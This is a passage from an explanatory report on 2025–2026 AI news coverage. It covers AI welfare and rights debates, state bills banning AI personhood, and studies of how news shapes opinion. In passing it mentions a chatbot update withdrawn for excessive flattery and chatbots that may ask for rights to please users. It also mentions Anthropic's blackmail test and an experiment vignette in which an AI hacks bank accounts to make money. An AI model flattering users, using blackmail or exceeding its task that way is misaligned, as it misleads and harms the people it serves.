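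Other evidence suggests this doesn't happen everywhere. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. A large new customer helps pay for existing power lines, which lowers everyone else's share. The benefit can disappear when a region runs short of power plants and has to pay for new ones, as happened in PJM's region.

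Electricity costs were a prominent issue in the elections of November 4, 2025. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill won the governorship after promising to freeze rates. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, after saying that the centers should pay their fair share. John McAuliff, who campaigned largely on data centers, took a Republican's seat in Virginia's House of Delegates. In Georgia, two Democrats defeated Republican members of the commission that regulates electricity rates, each with more than 60% of the vote.

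Many news stories overstated the evidence by presenting these results as a revolt against data centers. Democrats did well across the country that day, including in places where data centers weren't an issue. In Georgia, city elections in Atlanta also brought out Democratic voters, and much of the increase in electricity bills came from fuel costs and a nuclear plant that went billions of dollars over budget. McAuliff's victory is stronger evidence because he campaigned mainly on data centers, but it was only one district.

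Companies still took the complaint seriously. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers would not raise residents' bills.

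## AI sentience and AI rights in the news and in state legislatures

Several of the best-known 2025 news stories about whether AI systems might have interests of their own appeared within three weeks in August. They covered a new Claude feature, protests by ChatGPT customers, an essay by a Microsoft executive, and an advocacy group that names a chatbot as a cofounder.

### Anthropic's welfare program

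The subject had reached the general press in April, when Anthropic announced a research program on model welfare. *Exploring model welfare* (2025) called the possible consciousness of AI models "an open question" and noted that scientists had not agreed on the answer or on how to look for one. The company planned to study when an AI system's welfare would deserve moral consideration, whether models show preferences or signs of distress, and which inexpensive precautions might help.

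The New York Times (2025) covered Anthropic's AI welfare research program the day it was announced, under a headline asking whether AI systems should have rights if they become conscious, though the announcement didn't mention rights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches AI welfare research program* (2025) followed the announcement more closely and described a young research field with two main questions: whether future AI could be conscious and, if so, what to do for its welfare.

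On August 15, Anthropic let two versions of Claude end conversations with abusive users. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that Claude should do this only after several failed attempts to redirect the user, or when the user asks it to, and not when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. The user can start a new chat immediately. Anthropic called this a low-cost precaution for the models' welfare, "in case such welfare is possible".

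In tests before its release, Claude showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" when users kept asking for harmful content, and it tended to end such chats when it could. This is weak evidence of feelings, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and it would probably avoid them whether or not it felt anything. The better argument for letting Claude end chats is that doing so hardly affects users, so even a small chance of preventing suffering could justify it.

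Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* mentioned the welfare research but opened with how the feature might affect "jailbreaking", or tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. A reader could have taken it for a story about a security update.

### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands of people complained, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman on "how much of an attachment some people have to specific AI models". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

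Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the views of a small group of committed users.

Some of these users talked about rights, but they meant their own. One wrote about choosing which model to talk to, "That's a basic right that you took away." Attachment to a chatbot also doesn't show that someone thinks it is conscious. People can grieve when a favorite café closes without thinking the café could suffer. A headline about a "rights" protest over an AI model could easily have led readers to think the protesters wanted rights for the model.

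The protest continued long after OpenAI restored the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. By then, some families had blamed the model in lawsuits over their relatives' deaths.

### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

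In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made the best-known argument against taking AI welfare seriously. He predicted that within two or three years developers would be able to build a system that seems conscious in every way, with a personality, a long memory, apparent goals and claims to have experiences. Because nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, users' claims that the system was suffering would be very hard to rebut. Suleyman expected some users to campaign for AI rights. He thought this would worsen delusions and dependence on chatbots, and draw attention away from the welfare of people and animals.

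He therefore wanted companies to build AI "for people; not to be a person". He thought they should not describe their AI as conscious, and should design it to remind users occasionally that it isn't. He called research on model welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

Much of this argument holds even if nobody ever finds out whether AI can be conscious, because the harms he describes come from what people believe. How companies would follow his advice is less clear. He considers most of the ingredients of a seemingly conscious system useful, including memory and the ability to plan, so a company would have to build nearly all of such a system and leave out only its claims to have feelings. A chatbot trained to deny having feelings would deny them even if it had some. This training may not remove much useful evidence, though, because chatbots learn to talk about feelings from human writing,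 so their claims to have them are poor evidence too.

Anthropic and Suleyman disagreed more about which mistake would be worse than about the facts. Anthropic worried about ignoring an AI system that could suffer, while Suleyman worried that millions of people would care for a system incapable of suffering. Both had commercial reasons for their positions. Concern for model welfare may make Anthropic seem unusually conscientious and its model unusually advanced, while Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, wanted customers to trust its Copilot assistant as a tool.

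### An advocacy group with chatbot members

The United Foundation of AI Rights, or UFAIR, was close to what Suleyman had warned about. Crouse (2025) reports in *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* that the entrepreneur Michael Samadi started the group after conversations with a chatbot. It drew wide attention in late August, when The Guardian wrote about it. UFAIR claimed to consist of three humans and seven AIs with names like Buzz and Maya, and to have formed at the AIs' request. In an October press release, which the blog RCN America TX (2025) reposted, Samadi said, "History will remember how we treated the first digital beings who spoke back."

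The chatbots' request is weak evidence that they wanted anything. They ran on GPT-4o, and Wu notes that OpenAI had withdrawn an update to that model in April because it was too flattering and agreeable. A chatbot with that tendency may well ask for rights when talking with someone who hopes it wants them.

Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* treated the group as a joke and compared its premise to "a giant bong rip". A writer for Aftermath had also planned something "quippy" about AI suffering, but read about the death of Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI that week. The writer concluded that AI ought to be able to suffer, "because it should suffer for this". Some critics suspected a commercial motive behind the discussion of AI consciousness. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) mentions their argument that companies use uncertainty about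 consciousness to deflect oversight.

| Frame | Example | What it tends to leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open scientific question | The New York Times' April headline | What the company gains from the question |
| Corporate publicity | The critics in The Regulatory Review | A company can profit from a question that is still worth asking |
| Delusion | Suleyman's essay | Whether a later system could really be conscious |
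| Curiosity piece | Futurism on UFAIR | The serious arguments on either side |

Nobody seems to have counted how often each frame appeared in 2025. Ackerman (2025), in *I've been researching generative AI for years*, rejected the debate altogether, arguing that people barely understand their own consciousness.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

On September 23, 2025, State Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill to settle the legal status of AI in Ohio. Claggett, a Republican, chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee. The main provisions in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* are:

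| Subject | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Sentience | AI systems are "nonsentient entities for all purposes" of state law |
| Personhood | No AI system can be a legal person or "be considered to possess consciousness" |
| Marriage | Any marriage between an AI system and a human or another AI system is void |
| Company office | No AI system can be an officer, director or manager |
| Property | No AI system can own anything, and its assets belong to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it |
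| Harm | The "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" is responsible, and developers may be liable for defects |
| Reporting | Owners or developers must notify the authorities after a death, a serious injury or major property damage |

The liability rule is unclear because the bill defines an "owner" as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, but doesn't explain how to divide responsibility between an owner and a user. If a court applied it to a case like the Raines', OpenAI would count as an owner because it operates ChatGPT, and Adam would be the user. The bill also protects developers from liability for a user's "mere misuse" unless someone proves negligence or a design defect, and OpenAI alleges misuse in the Raines' case.

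Another provision concerns "piercing the corporate veil", or holding a company's owners responsible for what the company owes. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) explains that parent companies and key stakeholders would be liable only in certain circumstances, such as when they deliberately gave a subsidiary too little money to pay for the damage it might cause. The provision addresses a way that companies can already avoid blame without AI personhood.

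### How the bill became a story about marriage

Marriage takes up one of the bill's twelve sections, but it got much of the attention. The comedian Stephen Colbert mocked Claggett on *The Late Show*. Fox News explained the main provisions under the subheading "What Ohio's AI marriage ban would do", although the article also covered property, company office and liability. Signal Ohio mentioned the marriage ban before the liability rule, which its reporter considered perhaps more important.

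Claggett told Fox News, "We want the human to be liable for any misconduct." He didn't expect many people to marry AI systems, but the marriage ban would keep an AI system from acquiring a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone who can't make them. That concern has some basis, though a narrower rule could address it.

*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) covered the same bill differently. It began with accountability, describing the bill as an attempt to outlaw the defense "it wasn't me, the AI did it", and turned to the jokes about marriage later. Its readers would probably have understood the bill as a rule for companies and the people who use AI, while someone who saw only Colbert's jokes might have thought Ohio was banning something nobody does.

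Two headlines in September 2026 described the same Kentucky proposal differently. Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, wanted to establish that AI is not a person and that criminals can't use it to escape liability. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) emphasized legal status, while *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) emphasized crime. Both headlines were accurate, but most readers would see only the first as a story about AI rights.

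### Laws and bills in other states

Idaho barred AI personhood before ChatGPT existed, and its law has been in force since July 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The news stories of 2025 can't have caused these laws, though they may have encouraged later ones. In 2026 the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Representative Cody Maynard, mentioned "stories of people trying to marry AI companions", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The stories gave him an argument for the bill, but he might have sponsored it without them.

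| State | What the measure does | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | Bars personhood for AI | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Bars personhood for AI | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Stops courts and agencies from recognizing AI, land, plants or bodies of water as persons | Enacted in 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from legal definitions such as "natural person" | Signed in 2026 |
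| Oklahoma | Bars personhood for AI and other inanimate objects | Passed the House 94 to 2, with no final passage recorded by late April 2026 |
| Missouri | Declares AI nonsentient and bars personhood, marriage, property and company office | Died in May 2025, and a new version died in 2026 |
| Ohio | Much like Missouri's bill | Not passed, and unlikely to pass before the session ends in December 2026 |
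| Kentucky | Bars AI personhood and the use of AI as a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

The Regulatory Review also lists bills in Washington and South Carolina as pending in June 2026. That list may be out of date, because it still includes Tennessee's and Missouri's bills, which were no longer pending. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor had signed that state's bill, and Missouri's had died when the legislature adjourned.

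Not every measure was aimed mainly at AI. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill to deny legal status to nonhuman things, including AI, the weather and astronomical objects. He described it as a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied their definitions and a list of 11 excluded categories from Utah's law. The number of states with such measures is therefore a poor measure of how many legislatures seriously debated AI consciousness.

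The Utah and Idaho laws deny AI legal personhood but don't address whether AI is sentient. The Ohio and Missouri bills deny personhood and also address sentience. Missouri's first version came seven months before Ohio's, and the two states' texts may share a template. Strohacker notes that Ohio's bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, and Missouri's 2026 version also defines it.

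The Missouri House committee on emerging issues approved the state's 2026 bill 10 to 0, according to House records, but the bill then stalled. Ungovr, a website that tracks state law, attributes this to the Trump administration's demand that states defer to federal AI policy and to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money. Missouri's other broad AI bills also died, so the bill's failure doesn't suggest that legislators had become more favorable to AI personhood.

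Ohio's bill had three hearings in October and November 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists no later hearings. In November 2026, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state still had no substantial AI rules.

### Would personhood let companies escape blame?

Supporters of these bills fear that a company could deploy an AI agent, let it cause harm, and then blame the agent. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Ohio legislators that the bill would close this "dangerous loophole". Maynard made a similar argument in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) and told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would".

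The loophole that bans on AI personhood are meant to close doesn't exist yet, at least in this form. No state treats an AI system as a person, so someone injured by one has to sue a human being or a company. The bans are precautions in case a future court or legislature changes that. Unlike most tools, an AI agent can do things that its user neither ordered nor expected. This raises hard questions about liability, including who should have supervised the agent, that a ban on personhood doesn't answer.

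Even if a state did make AI systems legal persons, companies would not automatically escape liability, because the legislature could still hold them liable. For example, a delivery robot might injure a cyclist who wins $400,000 in damages. If the robot isn't a legal person, the company that runs it pays. If the legislature made the robot a person with $5,000 in the bank and held only the robot liable, the cyclist would get $5,000. If it made the robot a person but kept the company liable, the cyclist would still get $400,000.

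Existing law separates personhood from liability. An employer generally has to pay for harm an employee negligently causes on the job, even though the employee is a person. A dog isn't a person, and its owner can be liable when it bites someone. Shareholders usually lose no more than they invested when their company can't pay its debts, but that protection comes from a rule separate from the company's legal personhood. In most states an ordinary business partnership is also a legal entity distinct from its partners, yet the partners can owe its debts personally.

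Company law also explains why the sponsors worry. Businesses set up subsidiaries with few assets to limit their losses, and they might use AI persons in the same way if lawmakers let them. Lawmakers could prevent this by banning AI personhood, or by requiring the company behind an AI system always to pay for harm the system causes, perhaps with compulsory insurance. The second rule would help victims whatever legislators thought about AI consciousness.

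### Can a statute settle whether AI is sentient?

Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, agree that people shouldn't be able to marry chatbots and think today's AI is probably not conscious, but they object to the ban's declaration that AI systems are nonsentient. They argue that whether animals have feelings is a question of fact, and that the law can refuse to let people marry animals without denying that animals feel anything.

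Claggett told Evans that he wanted to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient", and based the distinction on the belief that God made humans in his image. This explanation makes it harder for a supporter to argue that the bill only declares AI nonsentient for legal purposes, much as the law treats a company as a person without claiming that it is a human being. The belief may give someone a reason to reserve personhood for humans, but it doesn't show that nothing else can feel, and most people who hold it would agree that dogs can.

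The declaration also adds little to the bill, since the rules on marriage, property and liability would work without it. It would matter mainly if someone later proposed welfare standards for AI. Such standards, like laws against animal cruelty, wouldn't require personhood.

Tony Rost, who runs a group called The Harder Problem, argues in The Regulatory Review that these laws close the question permanently. That is too strong, because a legislature can repeal a statute. But repeal takes effort, and none of the measures he reviewed would expire or require legislators to look at new evidence. He suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to renew the ban, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. Either change would leave the ban in force for now.

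He also fears that the laws could discourage research, as a 1996 restriction on federal funding discouraged research on gun violence. The comparison is weak because that restriction applied to the agency that funded the research, while the personhood bills don't restrict research funding.

The more practical problem with Ohio's bill is its definition of AI. It covers any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", and Cory Scott of Cleveland State University told legislators that this would include spellcheck and GPS navigation. The bill probably wouldn't stop someone with an AI-driven brain implant from marrying, a possibility Alexander and Simon raise, because it denies personhood only to AI systems. The broad definition matters more for the reporting rule, which might require a report whenever a driver using GPS has a serious crash.

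TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill partly for this reason and called its liability rules "an existential risk" for developers. It argued that product liability law already covers defective designs. Scott disagreed because that law generally doesn't treat software as a product. But he worried about the cost to software companies and wanted an exemption for open-source developers. He also suggested requiring chatbots to disclose regularly that they aren't human, similar to Suleyman's proposal. Claggett promised to tighten the definition.

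## Whether news coverage changes opinion

Politicians follow the news more closely than most voters do. The sponsor of Oklahoma's AI personhood bill, for example, mentioned stories of people trying to marry chatbots. But coverage can lead to regulation through public opinion only if it reaches ordinary voters and changes both their worries and the policies they favor.

### How much AI news people see

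In June 2025, 47% of adults told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. People often misremember what they have read, so Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025), in *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, looked at the pages people opened. They bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 adult members of a probability panel who had agreed to let an app track their devices. Software searched the pages for AI terms, and a model separated passing mentions from pages that focused on AI or indicated active interest in it, such as a chatbot's website.

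| What people visited during the month | Share of adults |
| --- | --- |
| Any page that mentioned AI | 93% |
| A news page that mentioned AI | 52% |
| A page focused on AI, including AI tools and searches | 49% |
| The website of an AI tool | 13% |
| A news article that discussed AI in depth | 8% |

Many of the mentions were trivial, such as a link to Meta's AI tool in the margin of a Facebook page. People who opened any AI-focused pages typically opened three in the month. The in-depth news articles included stories about Nvidia and the stock market, celebrities petitioning the president over AI and copyright, and a man whom a chatbot had falsely described as a criminal. Of these, only the story about the man seems likely to frighten readers.

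The 8% is probably too low. The records leave out television, mobile apps, untracked work computers, video, and social media feeds that require a login. The software also couldn't read articles behind a paywall, so a subscriber who read a long New York Times story about chatbots might not be counted. The figure also covers only one month. Over a year, the share of people who read such an article could be anywhere from 8%, if the same people read them every month, to 96%, if different people did each month.

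Still, the browsing data make it unlikely that most Americans regularly read long articles about AI's dangers. They probably came across the subject mainly in headlines, short clips and conversation.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three 2024 experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, a paid survey website. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

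Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines with opening lines about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that style would not differ between the groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

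The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
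| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
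| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The only result that supports the critics is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Study 3, every group, including people who had just read about extinction, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

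Ratings are not an ideal test of distraction, because someone can rate extinction higher without rating anything else lower. But a senator's time and a foundation's money are limited, so spending more on one risk leaves less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts the result for individuals but considers the effect on institutions an open question. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes made a more modest claim than the study's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing awareness of present ones.

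### Stronger effects from longer texts

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a much larger effect on a narrower belief. In a preregistered 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans, some participants read a short text about how much energy AI uses, others read one about how AI could save energy, and a control group read neither. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. Reading about AI's energy use lowered the average by 29 points, and reading about how AI could save energy raised it by 21.

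Some of the 29 points may come from people repeating what they had just read. But the negative text, which was only about energy, also lowered ratings of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points. Whether the text quoted a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

Explicit warnings of catastrophe can also change people's views quickly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe risks. Afterward, the participants saw AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they worried more about people losing control of AI, perhaps partly because the researchers asked about different statements before and after. The researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers, so some participants may have changed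 their answers because they guessed what the researchers expected.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while existential risk had the least. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups, which want to know which message works best, a different question from whether ordinary news coverage has any effect.

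All of these experiments paid people to read carefully and measured their opinions within minutes. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. Someone who skimmed the same article would probably change their mind less, and might have forgotten it by the time a pollster called.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed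 it largely unimpeded.

Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Of these people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

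The event had no control group. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who completed the first survey did not complete the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the average would have risen even if nobody changed their mind much. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous.

The audience was also unusually concerned about AI. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 YouGov poll. The researchers were the speaker and the moderator, so they had an interest in the result. The larger change among newcomers is plausible, since they had more to learn, but an hour-long event that people chose to attend is poor evidence of how news affects people who didn't seek it out.

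### Blame and consciousness

News stories often describe chatbots as if they had intentions. Critics worry that this leads people to believe the software is conscious, or to blame it instead of the company. Hou and colleagues tested part of this concern in their main experiment. Between January and May 2026, 718 people read explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

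The two versions had similar effects on opinions. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence of little or no difference on every measure but one, where the result was inconclusive. The measures included how people ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harm. Human-like language may still affect opinions when people encounter it every day for years, or in a story about a death instead of a neutral explanation.

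The events in a story may matter more than the wording. In a small experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They did not rate the company that made the AI, so we don't know how much they would have blamed it. The result suggests that readers will blame an AI if a story shows it choosing to do harm without mentioning its maker.

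*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) found that explanations can affect how people think about AI consciousness. Participants defined AI in their own words before and after reading an explanation of it. At first, some described a sentient, autonomous entity. The two most effective explanations made people focus less on sentience and more on how AI finds patterns in data. But people who have just read an explanation are likely to repeat it, so their beliefs may not have changed.

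Dreksler and colleagues asked people to imagine working for a company whose AI model they had come to believe had subjective experience. Some read that the project had safeguards, some read that it lacked them, and some read nothing about them, and this strongly affected support for the project. Among members of the public who read nothing about safeguards, 42% supported the project and 34% opposed it. None of these experiments used news stories about AI rights, such as those on Anthropic's welfare program, so the effect of that coverage is unknown.

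### Does worry lead to support for regulation?

People who see more risk in AI are much more likely to want it restricted. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from 1,099 American adults in the 2023 AIMS survey. Perceived risk was the average agreement with four statements: that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. The study also measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems.

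Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar demographics, politics and levels of trust. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support for a slowdown and 0.59 in support for bans. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely answers vary. It was 1.62 points for perceived risk and 1.56 for support for a slowdown, both on seven-point scales, so the result for a slowdown converts to

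0.49 × 1.56 / 1.62 ≈ 0.47

Someone who rated the risk one point higher tended to support a slowdown about half a point more. Trust also mattered, but less. People who trusted the government to regulate AI supported restrictions more, and people who trusted AI technology supported them less.

This correlation can't show which opinion came first. One person may become frightened after reading about chatbots and suicide, and decide that the government should act. Another may have long wanted the government to restrain technology companies, and so readily agree that their newest product is dangerous. Both would give the same answers in a single survey. Bullock and colleagues hypothesized that perceived risk "increases" support for regulation. They call this hypothesis "supported", but acknowledge that they couldn't test cause and effect with these data.

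Agreement bias may explain part of the correlation, since someone who agrees with every statement would score high on both perceived risk and support for bans. But it can't explain all of it, because people who agreed with statements such as "I trust chatbots" tended to oppose bans, whereas agreement bias would make them more likely to support bans.

An experiment is a better way to find out whether worry changes policy views. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the text about AI's energy use increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on a 200-point scale. That is less than a fifth of its effect on beliefs about AI and the environment, and about half of its effect on views of AI's impact on humanity. The evidence for the 5-point increase is fairly weak. The planned test for an increase gave a p-value of 0.027, but a test for a change in either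 direction would have given about 0.05.

People can learn that a product uses a lot of electricity without supporting a new law to address it. Bullock and colleagues cite another experiment, by Heinrich and Witko, in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology. So worry probably increases support for regulation, but by less than the correlation in the AIMS survey might suggest.

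### Coverage and opinion over time

Pew Research Center (2026) found almost no change in concern about AI between its surveys of August 12–18, 2024, and June 9–15, 2025. The number of headlines mentioning AI on a single Monday in August nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025. In the three weeks before the June survey, a judge let Megan Garcia's lawsuit proceed, Anthropic disclosed its blackmail test, and Dario Amodei warned of mass unemployment among white-collar workers. If alarming coverage strongly affected opinion, concern should have risen as coverage grew.

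The flat trend suggests that coverage did not have a strong effect, but it could have had a weak one. If half of adults saw frightening stories and one in twenty of them became more concerned than excited as a result, the share of all adults who are more concerned than excited would rise by 2.5 points. That is about the smallest change that two Pew surveys can distinguish from chance. Good news about AI could also have offset some of the effect of bad news.

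Gallup's question about the country's most important problem is a more direct test of agenda-setting, and still only about 1% of respondents named technology in late 2026. People may have been more worried about inflation and immigration, but news coverage clearly did not make AI a leading national concern.

None of this shows how the public reacted to the chatbot stories of late summer and fall 2025, because Pew conducted its survey before Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules and before the Raine family sued OpenAI. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey in October 2025 found attitudes similar to those in its 2022 survey. This comparison doesn't help much in judging the stories' effect, because attitudes could have improved after 2022 and then worsened after the lawsuit. The similarity is also puzzling, because Pew recorded a large increase in concern between those years.

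Several 2026 polls found more pessimism. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, and the share who expected fewer jobs rose by 14. The share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose by only 5 points, from 69% to 74%, slightly more than chance would explain. As in the experiment on energy use, worry changed more than policy views, though support for more regulation had less room to rise.

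Pessimism continued to grow later in the year, according to a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Park found that concern about AI's effect on education had also risen, mainly among young adults. But Pew Research Center's main measure had reached only 52% in June.

Pessimism increased after the chatbot stories, which is consistent with the stories causing it. But the same months brought a weaker job market for young graduates, more data centers and millions of new chatbot users, so the timing fits several explanations. The same problem arises in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares Swiss surveys from 2022 and 2023, finds that acceptance of AI fell, and concludes that media coverage "likely played a major role". The study didn't test that conclusion, and many Swiss people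 also used ChatGPT for the first time in those years, which could also explain the decline.

### Other possible causes

*Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that people's concern about AI was related to whether they had used a chatbot and to their trust in science. Studies disagree about whether people more familiar with AI worry about it more. In the 2023 AIMS data, people who more often used AI or came across news and stories about it saw slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.11). In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more often very excited, so they may just have had stronger opinions. The AIMS measure combines using AI with hearing about it, so it can't show whether either one reassures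 people.

In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. People can become worried without news coverage, for example when their employer replaces a colleague with software. But if experience at work were the main cause, white-collar workers should be more pessimistic than blue-collar workers, whose jobs AI has affected less. The similar percentages suggest that many people got the idea from somewhere else, possibly the news, social media or friends.

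In the AIMS data, people who trusted AI companies less saw more risk in AI. Distrust may help explain why so many Americans are worried, but it doesn't explain the recent increase in worry well. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI rose between 2023 and 2025. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 76% thought businesses weren't open enough about how they use AI, about the same as the year before.

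**Party cues.** Voters often adopt the positions of politicians they like and reject those of politicians they dislike. Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in June 2025. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious. President Trump's support for the industry may have made Democrats more suspicious of it and reassured some Republicans. But his support can't easily explain why Republicans also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives in Quinnipiac's polls.

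Partisan media had little influence on public opinion of AI researchers, at least until early 2025. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that political ideology and media habits predicted opinions of climate science much better than opinions of AI science. Dror Walter, who led the study, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet". If conservative and liberal outlets had given their audiences very different views of AI, media habits should have predicted those views better. But the study can't rule out that outlets of all kinds influenced people in the same direction.

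### When opinion shapes the news

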